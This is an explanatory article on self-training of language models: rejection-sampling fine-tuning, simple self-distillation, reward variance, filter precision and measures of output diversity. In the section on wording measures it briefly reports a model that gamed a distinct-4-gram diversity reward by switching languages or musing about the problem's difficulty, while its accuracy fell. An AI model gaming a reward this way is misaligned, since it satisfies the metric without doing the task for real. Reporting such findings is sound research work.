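# Diversity of self-generated training data in fine-tuning, and how to measure it

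## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on its own outputs?

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. People usually do this to improve the model at some kind of task, using good answers from human experts or a stronger model. They can also use the model's own outputs. Researchers sample answers from the model, may discard some, and train the same model on the rest. The resulting model is often better than the original at mathematics, programming or following instructions.

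It is a little strange that fine-tuning a model on its own answers works, since the original model could already produce every one of them. One proposed explanation is that a large sample covers more ways of answering than a single attempt does, and training on this diversity improves the model. Judging this explanation requires some background on how a model generates text and how fine-tuning uses that text.

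### Sampling from a model

A language model takes in a text, the prompt (x), and produces another, the response (y). It builds the response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying these along a whole response gives the probability of that response:

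$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. A model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Sampling means drawing a response from this distribution by picking a token at random according to the probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the response ends. Eight draws for one mathematics problem might give eight different proofs, or one proof in eight wordings. When the draws don't depend on each other, this is called independent sampling, or IID sampling in papers.

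Two settings change what comes out. Temperature (T) raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Take a step at which only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (unchanged) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
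| T = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| T = 2, keeping the top two tokens | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. The last row uses top-k truncation, which keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, the other common form of truncation, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

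The order of these operations affects which tokens survive. The software that Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used to generate their data in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. With top-p set to 0.85 in the example, tokens A and B together reach 0.90 at T = 1, so C drops out. At T = 2 they reach only 0.81, so C survives. The same truncation setting therefore keeps more of the unlikely tokens when the temperature is high, and a response of several thousand tokens gives them many chances to be sampled. When Zhang and colleagues sampled programs at T = 2 with no truncation, about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code.

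### What supervised fine-tuning does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a data set D of prompts paired with responses and adjusts the parameters so that those responses become more probable. It does this by minimizing a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To compute the loss, we take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token in a response, add these up, and average the totals over the data set. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so training pushes much harder to raise the second token's probability. The prompt only provides context, and its tokens usually add nothing to the loss.

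This formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, so if D contains a wrong answer, SFT makes it more probable, just as it would a right one. The quality of the training therefore depends entirely on the choice of D.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the textbook case, in which D comes from human experts or superior AI models. Training on a superior model's outputs is called distillation, and it is common. For example, the SFT data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, came mainly from two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Data is self-generated when no outside model writes the responses, which can be arranged in several ways.

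### Training on everything the model writes

The barest arrangement is simple self-distillation: sample responses, check nothing, and run SFT on them. Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, took about 10,000 competitive programming problems and sampled one solution to each. They removed empty responses and one-line stubs, but ran no tests on the rest. One of their models, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, then went from solving 42.4% of the problems in the benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 on a single attempt to solving 55.3%. All six models they tried improved. (Part of the explanation is that temperature and truncation shift the sampled text away from the model's ordinary distribution, so the model is not quite copying itself.)

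Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs can also make it worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a project on long multi-step tasks, reports the same kind of training on GLM-4.6, with 1,181 records of the model's own work. Without a filter, the average benchmark score fell from 0.405 to 0.205. With the same number of records filtered for quality, it rose slightly, to 0.421. This result is compatible with the earlier one on single programs, because long agent runs are a different kind of task, but it shows that raw outputs are not always safe to train on.

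### Keeping only the correct answers

Most self-training uses a filter. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out its reasoning for a large set of questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned the original model on it. The improved model then generated the next round's data, and the process repeated until progress stopped. For questions the model got wrong, *STaR* supplied the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. Without this step the process stalls, because questions the model never solves contribute no data. With it, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J reached 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. The method was inspired by expert iteration, an older reinforcement learning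 technique in which a learner repeatedly improves by imitating the output of a slower, stronger search process.

In each round, STaR used only the model's most probable attempt at each question, so there was no variety among answers to the same question. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled many answers to each question and gave the method its current name, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They first fine-tuned a model on human solutions to grade-school word problems. They then sampled up to 100 solutions per problem from that model at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded those with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic. When several solutions used an identical list of equations, they kept only one. They added the remaining solutions to the human ones and fine-tuned the pre-trained model again. For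 LLaMA-7B, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

Interest in diversity starts with the counts behind that result. LLaMA-7B produced about 53 correct solutions per problem, but only about five with different equations. LLaMA-33B produced about 89 correct solutions, fewer than three of them with different equations, and gained nothing from RFT. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the number of distinct solutions is the key factor in RFT. The counts suggest this, but the two models also differ in many other ways, and in the same experiments stronger models gained less from extra data of any kind.

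Sampling and filtering is now routine. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods of generating training data with language models follow those two steps, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls RFT a standard method for training agents. The best-known large example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used a round of rejection sampling and SFT between two stages of reinforcement learning (training that raises the probability of responses that earn a high score). According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), that round used 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the model's own checkpoint and about 200,000 samples of other kinds. *GLM-5* (2026) also builds part of its SFT data by rejection sampling. Its agent data keeps faulty steps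 in the text but excludes them from the loss, so that the model can learn to recover from an error without learning to make it.

The number of responses per prompt (K) in the training set varies a lot between recipes. *ActICL* (2026), which trains models to gather their own examples before answering, keeps 4,000 fully correct attempts from each model, with at most two per query. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, draws four candidates per query and keeps about a million examples after filtering.

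The model that generates the data can also be a different checkpoint from the one trained on it. Yuan and colleagues sampled from a fine-tuned model and then trained the pre-trained model it came from. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* likewise samples from a version that has been through reinforcement learning and trains a clean earlier checkpoint on the result. Practitioners count all of this as self-training because the data comes from the same model family, but the model generating the data in these cases has had training that the model learning from it lacks.

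### When the model writes the prompts too

In the methods described so far, the questions came from outside the model. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the model write most of them. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, and had it generate new tasks with answers. To keep the prompts diverse, they added a new instruction to the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction was below a threshold. This produced about 52,000 instructions. In a hand check of 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every respect, yet fine-tuning GPT-3 on the set raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on a 100-point scale of overlap with reference answers. Some of that gain came from the low baseline. The original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, so it could improve a lot just by learning to answer.

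More recent systems, called self-play systems, both generate tasks and check the solutions. In the system of Zhao and colleagues, one model proposes programming puzzles and solves them, and the system checks the answers by running the code. The model's reward for proposing a puzzle is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never succeeds, so a puzzle solved once in four tries gets a reward of 0.75. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one model writes a simpler, related problem for each unsolved mathematics problem, another model attempts it, and the proof-checking software Lean verifies the result. Where no such checker exists, some systems use a majority vote among the model's own answers, as Agent0 does according to *Learning What to Practice* (2026).

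*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and finds it concentrated in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Much of it trains by reinforcement learning instead of SFT. The main change for diversity is that the model now determines how varied the prompts are, as well as how varied the answers to each prompt are.

### Counting success: pass@1 and pass@k

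For tasks with checkable answers the usual score is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is plain accuracy on a single attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and supplied the standard way of estimating it. Draw n responses to a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

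$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

Suppose one problem can be solved only by method P and another only by method Q. Model A always tries P, so it solves the first problem every time and the second never, and its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 0.5. Model B picks P or Q with equal probability on each attempt, so its pass@1 is also 0.5. But its chance of failing a given problem four times in a row is 1 in 16, so its pass@4 is about 0.94.

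Chen and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the temperature. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because with many attempts the extra variety helps more than the extra errors hurt.

Pass@k measures success, so a larger gain in pass@5 than in pass@1 does not by itself show that a model's outputs stayed diverse. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign of preserved diversity that pass@5 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose by 18.1 points while pass@1 rose by 12.9. But if a model's success rate on a problem goes from 5% to 10%, pass@1 rises by 5 points and pass@5 by about 18, from 22.6% to 41.0%, even if every correct answer is word for word the same.

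### Cause and prediction

Two claims about diversity are easy to confuse. The causal claim is that making the training data more diverse, while holding the model, the prompts and the amount of data fixed, makes the model improve more. The predictive claim is that a diversity score computed before training indicates how much the model will improve.

A diversity score can predict gains from fine-tuning even if diversity doesn't cause them. Some models might write more varied answers and also, for unrelated reasons, learn more from fine-tuning. The score would then predict gains well, but adding variety to the data would achieve nothing. It's also possible that a variety of approaches does help, but the score fails to predict gains because it measures only differences in wording.

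This second possibility is plausible. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, observe that independent samples are often surface variations on a single strategy. Havrilla and colleagues note that some diversity measures track later performance while others do not, depending on the task. Two questions therefore need different experiments: whether making the data more diverse causes a larger gain, and whether a diversity score taken before training predicts the gain.

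## How can a model learn anything from text it already knows how to write?

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) connects this theorem to the puzzle of why a model gains anything from its own answers. A filter that compares answers with a known solution avoids the limit by adding outside information, but simple self-distillation worked without such a filter.

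### Unaltered samples give no direction

Each step of SFT moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of the training responses. That direction is the gradient ∇ log p(y|x), a list with one slope for each parameter, which statisticians call the score. Suppose the responses come from the model itself at temperature 1, with no truncation and no filter. Averaging the score over everything the model might write gives

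$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

The probability cancels, and what remains is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is 1 whatever the parameters are.

A model might have only two possible responses, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and a single logistic parameter that shifts probability from B to A. The slope of log p with respect to that parameter is then 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. A appears four times as often, but each A has a quarter of the effect of each B, in the opposite direction, so the expected slope is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A sample of 100 responses might contain 84 As, which gives an average slope of 0.04 towards A, or just as easily 76, which gives 0.04 towards B. This sampling noise shrinks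 as the sample grows.

The identity holds for each prompt separately, so choosing different prompts isn't enough to break it. It can break if the sampling differs from the model's ordinary distribution, for instance in temperature, or if a filter removes some of the outputs. It can also break if the prompt changes between sampling and training. For example, STaR sampled reasoning with the answer given as a hint, then trained on that reasoning with the hint removed from the prompt.

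Training runs are also finite. After the first random step, the model is no longer the one that wrote the data. Unlimited fresh data from the original model would pull it back, since the loss is lowest when the two distributions match. A fixed data set pulls it towards the sample instead (84% A, in the example), and with one response per prompt, a perfect fit would mean repeating that response every time. Real training stops far short of this, and the identity does not describe what a network learns along the way, which may be useful. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 passes over text that Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote without a prompt, at temperature 1 and without truncation, slightly improved that model's arithmetic. The same recipe did not improve LLaMA-3.2-1B's arithmetic.

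### What a filter can teach

Now let a check mark each response as correct (reward r = 1) or wrong (r = 0), and let P be the model's chance of success on one prompt. The gradient of P is the direction in which the model improves fastest on that prompt:

$$\nabla P=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log p_\theta\big]=\mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\ \nabla\log p_\theta\big)$$

The last step follows from the identity above, because a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and the average score is zero. So the model can learn from this prompt only to the extent that success and the score vary together across its own responses.

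A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For a reward that is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(P(1−P)), and therefore

$$\|\nabla P\|\le\sqrt{P(1-P)}\;\sqrt{\lambda}$$

where λ is the variance of the score along whichever direction in parameter space has the most of it. If A is the correct response in the two-response model, both standard deviations are 0.4, the bound is 0.16, and the true gradient is also 0.16. With billions of parameters the gradient can fall well below the bound, so a prompt of middling difficulty isn't guaranteed to teach anything. But a prompt on which every response succeeds, or every response fails, is guaranteed to teach nothing.

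| Success rate P | √(P(1−P)) | Chance that 16 samples all get the same mark | Average samples per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00003 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

RFT uses the same signal with a different weighting. The average score over correct responses alone is ∇P/P. At P = 1 the filter removes nothing and the average is zero again. At small P, each kept answer can change the model strongly, but correct answers are rare. Keeping four correct answers per prompt takes about 80 samples when P is 0.05, and it gives hard prompts more weight than keeping every correct answer would.

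Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that in reinforcement learning with any bounded reward, the gradient for a prompt vanishes when the model's responses all earn about the same reward, even if that reward is poor. Their upper bound on the gradient contains the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3, which makes it looser than the covariance bound when the standard deviation is small. They tested the small models GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation data sets, three of which contained many prompts with low rewards that barely varied between responses. Reinforcement learning hardly improved the rewards on those prompts. Raising the learning rate or sampling temperature did not solve the problem, but a short first phase of SFT did. For some data sets, SFT on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement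 learning to reach 96% of the reward it got after SFT on all of them.

That SFT phase used reference answers from outside the model, which give the model something to learn from even when it never succeeds on its own. RFT has to get its correct answers from the model's own samples.

Spread also matters when the reward is a score rather than a pass or fail. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward models, which are trained to score responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the minimum time ten times longer. This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, because the scores can still differ by tiny amounts. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters,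 a less accurate reward model with a larger spread sometimes led to better results than the true reward. The relevant variance is among responses to the same prompt. Rewards pooled over many prompts also vary because some prompts are easier than others, but that variation doesn't contribute to the gradient for any single prompt.

The choice of prompts affects the variance of the reward, and therefore how much the model can learn. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, derive a bound with the same √(P(1−P)) factor for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to its group. (For a group of G answers, *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) shows that the expected squared deviation from the group's average is P(1−P)(1−1/G), so a group of one provides no contrast.) Mahrooghi and colleagues then trained a small second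 model to predict the standard deviation of the reward from the question alone, and used it to pick questions before generating any answers. On a pool of over 3 million mathematics problems, five models reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended at 52.6% accuracy, compared with 48.3% under ordinary GRPO. These runs used reinforcement learning rather than SFT, but the same covariance argument applies to both, and the experiment intervened on reward variance and found that the models learned faster.

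However, reward variance does not measure how much the text varies. A model that writes a hundred quite different proofs, all wrong, has a reward variance of zero, while one that writes the same proof every time, with an error in half the copies, has the largest variance possible.

### How good the filter has to be

Real filters make mistakes. Suppose a filter keeps each correct answer with probability a and each wrong one with probability b. The share of correct answers among those it keeps, called its precision, is

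$$\frac{aP}{aP+b(1-P)}$$

and a model that fitted the kept answers exactly would succeed at this rate. With P = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, success would rise from 30% to 79%. If a equals b the filter is picking at random, and success stays at P.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a softer case, where someone picks one of K samples, favouring those with a higher reward r, and the next model trains only on the picks. If each model fits its training data exactly, the average of e^r rises each round by at least (K−1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the largest possible value of e^r. The gain again depends on variance in reward, which falls to zero over many rounds. When the preferences behind the picks differ from what users want, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially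 Curated Data* (2025) shows that the users' reward still rises as long as the two are not negatively correlated.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, put numbers on this for actual SFT. They sampled programs from Qwen3-4B, kept the number of programs in the training set at 1,300, and varied only the fraction that passed all the tests:

| Fraction of programs that are correct | Gain in pass@1 (points) |
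|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 |
| 0.50 | 3.59 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 |

The gain is close to proportional to precision. The exact-fit formula instead predicts a loss whenever precision drops below the model's own success rate. In a related comparison, training only on programs that failed at least one test barely changed pass@1 (−0.10 points) but lowered pass@8 by about 3 points, so wrong programs mostly neither helped nor hurt. Discarding three quarters of the correct candidates while keeping the training set the same size changed the result by only 0.03 points.

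The same pattern appeared in a harder task, writing a complete video game project. A strict filter, which required the game to launch without errors, raised the launch rate on unfamiliar kinds of game from 8.8% to 13.6% in one round. With a lenient filter, which accepted 887 of 888 candidates, the launch rate was almost unchanged at 8.6%. A filter that accepts nearly everything barely changes the distribution, so the gradient is again close to zero.

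A model can improve by training on its own filtered text even when the filter adds no outside information. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that models are often better at judging a response than at producing one. The good responses are already in the model's distribution, but finding them takes a search. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response to a prompt is intractable in the worst case. A model can therefore sample many responses, score them itself, and train on the best, so that it learns to produce directly what previously took a search.

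In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tried this on questions without reference answers. Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each question, then judged each solution with three different checks, five times per check. Training the model on only the solutions that passed every time raised its score on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition from 59.3% to 69.3%. When the model was asked only whether each solution was correct, the gain was about half as large (5.4 points).

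### Changing how the samples are drawn

Zhang and colleagues' simple self-distillation has no judge of any kind. The only real departure from the model's ordinary distribution was in the sampling settings. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct these were a temperature of 1.6, the top 20 tokens, and top-p 0.8. Behind the overall rise from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, the gains were largest on the harder problems:

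| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84.5 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 46.8 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 76.4 |
| Hard | 18.3 | 33.6 | 31.1 | 54.1 |

This benchmark has only 131 problems, but on an earlier version with 374, the same model rose from 45.8% to 54.3%. The other five models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points on v6. Outside competitive programming, the 30-billion-parameter models scored about the same as before, while some smaller ones got worse. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripting.

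Training improved the model more than choosing a better temperature did. Zhang and colleagues ran the untrained model at many temperatures to check whether training merely had the same effect as picking a better one. The untrained model's pass@1 ranged from 41.3% to 43.5%, and the trained model beat the best of these settings by 11.8 points. On hard problems at pass@5, the margin was 19.4 points.

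### Forks and locks

Their explanation starts from a distinction between two kinds of position in a program, which they call forks and locks. At a fork, several continuations are reasonable and lead to different solutions. For example, a function might begin with a loop or with a recursive call. At a lock, the context leaves essentially one right token, such as the value that has to follow "if n ==", but a long tail of wrong tokens still has some probability.

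Forks need a high temperature so that the model also tries less favoured approaches, but locks need a low one because a single wrong token can break the program. An ordinary decoder uses the same temperature at every position, so any setting is a compromise.

Sampling with truncation treats the two differently without anyone having to label them. Here is what happens to an invented fork and an invented lock, each with four possible tokens, at temperature 1.6 and top-p 0.8:

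| | Original | At T = 1.6 | After truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.23, 0.10 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.25, 0 |
| Lock | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.07, 0.07, 0.05 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The training data follow the probabilities in the last column. At the fork, the model learns to drop the unlikely token and spread its choices a little more evenly among the other three. At the lock, it learns to choose one token with certainty. The zero-gradient identity doesn't apply here because the model starts with the probabilities in the first column, not those in the last.

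Zhang and colleagues built a toy version in which a path succeeds only if it gets through an opening choice, one fork and three locks, so they could calculate the chance of success exactly. The original model does best at a temperature of 0.64, where it succeeds 8.3% of the time. After self-distillation, the best temperature is 2.09, and the model succeeds 13.8% of the time. At temperatures that high, the original succeeds only 0.3% of the time, because the heat makes wrong tokens more likely at the locks.

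The real model showed signs of the same thing. After training, the most probable tokens held more of the total probability, but raising the temperature made more alternatives available than it had before training. This fits the account of forks and locks, though it doesn't establish that it explains the whole gain.

### Two temperatures, multiplied

The effect of temperature by itself is simple to work out. Suppose the model perfectly learns the distribution that a training temperature produces, and then generates at an evaluation temperature. Leaving the rescaling aside, the second power acts on the result of the first:

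$$\Big(p^{1/T_{\text{train}}}\Big)^{1/T_{\text{eval}}}=p^{\,1/(T_{\text{train}}\,T_{\text{eval}})}$$

So the trained model at T_eval writes exactly like the original model at the product of the training temperature and T_eval, which Zhang and colleagues call the effective temperature. In the earlier example, T = 2 changed probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A model that has learned these new probabilities and then samples at T = 0.5 returns to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its training has no effect on what it writes.

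To test this, they trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on untruncated samples at five temperatures from 0.5 to 2, and evaluated each version at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Combinations with the same product of training and evaluation temperatures did perform similarly. For example, training at 2 and evaluating at 0.6 gives the same effective temperature, 1.2, as training at 1.5 and evaluating at 0.8. A quadratic function of the product accounted for three quarters of the variation in pass@1 (R² = 0.75) and peaked near 1.2.

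But if the fit were perfect, this training would be pointless, because setting the original model's temperature to 1.2 would give the same result. In their most extreme experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on samples drawn at T = 2 without truncation. Most of the samples contained no usable code, yet pass@1 still rose from 42.4% to 48.1%. The higher figure is the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and evaluation temperature, so it somewhat overstates the gain, but 62 of the 100 beat the original. An exact fit would have made the trained model identical to the original at temperature 1.8. Unless the original does far better there than at any temperature in the sweep, the gain came from where training did not fit the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues take the result as evidence that correct programs don't drive the improvement, which seems right, but their theory of perfect fit doesn't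 explain it either.

Truncation adds something that no change of temperature can. If S is the set of tokens that survive at some position and m is the total probability the model currently gives them, the loss at that position splits in two:

$$\text{loss}=-\log m+\text{(cross-entropy within }S)$$

The first term falls only when probability moves from the discarded tokens to the surviving ones. It lowers the probability of every token outside S, and this effect never fully disappears because m can approach 1 but not reach it. The second term adjusts the relative probabilities of the surviving tokens, making them more even when the training temperature is above 1. With truncation, the scores no longer track effective temperature as closely, but they are higher. In a set of shorter training runs, the best truncated recipe reached 49.7%, above every untruncated one.

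Zhang and colleagues also argue that no decoding setting could replace the training, because a decoder with one temperature and a cutoff can only keep the top few tokens at each position and raise all their probabilities to the same power. This is true of standard decoders, but a different decoder could choose a shortlist of tokens at one temperature and sample from it at another. Applied to the original model, it would exactly reproduce what a perfectly fitted student does, including the student in the toy example, whose whole advantage is therefore available without training. Their sweep did not include such a decoder, so it is unknown how much of the 11.8-point margin it would recover, though this would be easy to test.

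Training on raw samples can also make a model worse. When Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions, sampled at temperature 0.8 with top-p 0.95, its scores fell on both LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. With the self-judging filter, its scores rose on both. It is still unclear why the unfiltered result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, since the two experiments used different models, prompts and training recipes. Temperature may be part of the reason, because a value below 1 sharpens the distribution at forks as well as everywhere else, and Zhang and colleagues used between 1.1 and 1.6 for their Qwen models. But they also sampled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 0.8, with tighter truncation, and it gained 3.5 points.

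### One response per prompt is not zero diversity

Training on a single response per prompt (K = 1), as Zhang and colleagues did, still captures variety in how the model answers, so their result doesn't show that variety among answers to the same prompt is unnecessary. Each response is a random draw from everything the model might have written for its prompt, and the pooled data reflects that randomness. Suppose the model solves each of 10,000 problems by method P half of the time and by method Q the other half. One sampled answer per problem gives about 5,000 solutions of each kind. Eight answers to each of 1,250 problems would give the same mix.

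With K = 1, this variation can't be measured for each prompt, because estimating a variance takes at least two answers. The network can still learn from it across prompts. The beginning of a function involves a similar choice in thousands of different problems, and a model trained on a loop in one and a recursive call in the next can learn that both are options. Removing this variation from the data would require always choosing the most probable token instead of sampling at random.

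The experiment also does not show that the variation caused the gain. The same settings spread the model's choices at forks and cut off the wrong tokens at locks, and Zhang and colleagues did not vary one effect while holding the other fixed.

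## How can the spread of a model's outputs be measured?

To separate the effect of variety from the other effects of sampling, an experimenter first has to measure variety. Havrilla and colleagues, who rate measures by how widely they apply, what they cost to compute and how well they track later performance, conclude that no single one is definitive. Some measures compare wording, others compare meaning or method, and one uses only the model's probabilities. A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a model gives four answers to the question "What is 18 × 5?":

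| | Response | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 times 10 is 90 | halve one number, double the other |
| B | nine tens make exactly ninety | halve one number, double the other |
| C | 50 plus 40 is 90 | split 18 into 10 and 8 |
| D | 100 minus 10 is 90 | round 18 up to 20, then subtract |

A and B use the same method but share no words, while A, C and D use three different methods in much the same words.

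### Wording

An n-gram is n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses by the total number. The four answers contain 20 words, 15 of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.75. They contain 16 pairs of neighbouring words, 13 of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.81.

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score. For each response, it measures the share of n-grams that also occur in the other responses. The results are averaged, so a high value means low diversity. In answer A, 3 of the 5 words and 2 of the 4 word pairs occur in other answers. The geometric mean of these shares is √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.55. D also gets 0.55, C gets 0.32 and B gets 0, for an average of 0.35. Papers often report 1 minus this number, here 0.65, so that higher means more diverse.

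B scores as the most original answer on both measures, although it is the only one that repeats a method. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) calls this the difference between form and content, and proposes testing every diversity measure on each separately.

Wording measures are also easy to game. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that rewards answers for being both good and different from each other, using a trained classifier to judge difference. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a count of distinct 4-grams, pass@1 on competition mathematics fell below that of training with no diversity reward. The model often earned the diversity reward by writing in another language or reflecting on how hard the problem was.

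### Uncertainty at each step

Token entropy uses the model's probabilities instead of its texts. At each step it is

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where v runs over the possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token is certain and log m when m tokens are equally likely. For the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it is 0.90 (with natural logarithms). A temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 0.59, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 1.04.

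The entropy of the whole distribution of responses is the sum of the next-word entropies along a response, averaged over responses. Its exponential is the effective number of different texts the model might write. Suppose a response starts with "9", "nine", "50" or "100", each with probability 1/4, and the first word determines the rest. Only the first step has any entropy, log 4 = 1.39, so the effective number is 4. If each response has five words, the entropy rate is 0.28 per word.

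Entropy treats the choice between "9" and "nine" the same way as the choice between "9" and "50". Of the total entropy of 1.39, 1.04 comes from the choice of method and 0.35 from the choice of wording within a method. The token probabilities alone are not enough to calculate this split.

### Distance and variance in meaning

An embedding model turns each response into a vector, placing texts of similar meaning close together. The similarity of two vectors is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, and cosine distance is 1 minus that cosine. The mean distance over all pairs measures the spread. Suppose the cosine is 0.96 for responses A and B, 0.6 for C and D, and 0 for every other pair. The six distances are 0.04, 0.4 and four 1s, so their mean is 0.74. Real answers to a single question usually lie much closer together than in this example.

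Embedding variance starts from the average vector μ instead of from pairs. The covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, is the total variance, which equals the expected squared distance of a response from the average:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\|X-\mu\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2-\|\mu\|^2$$

This is the same information as the distance between pairs. If X and X′ are the embeddings of two independent samples, the average of their dot product is μ·μ, and so

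$$\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2-2\|\mu\|^2=2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$$

Most researchers scale embeddings to length 1. Then the average of ‖X‖² is 1, and the cosine of two vectors is simply their dot product, which gives

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=1-\|\mu\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos(X,X')\big]$$

A paper that reports both embedding variance and mean cosine distance has therefore reported one result twice.

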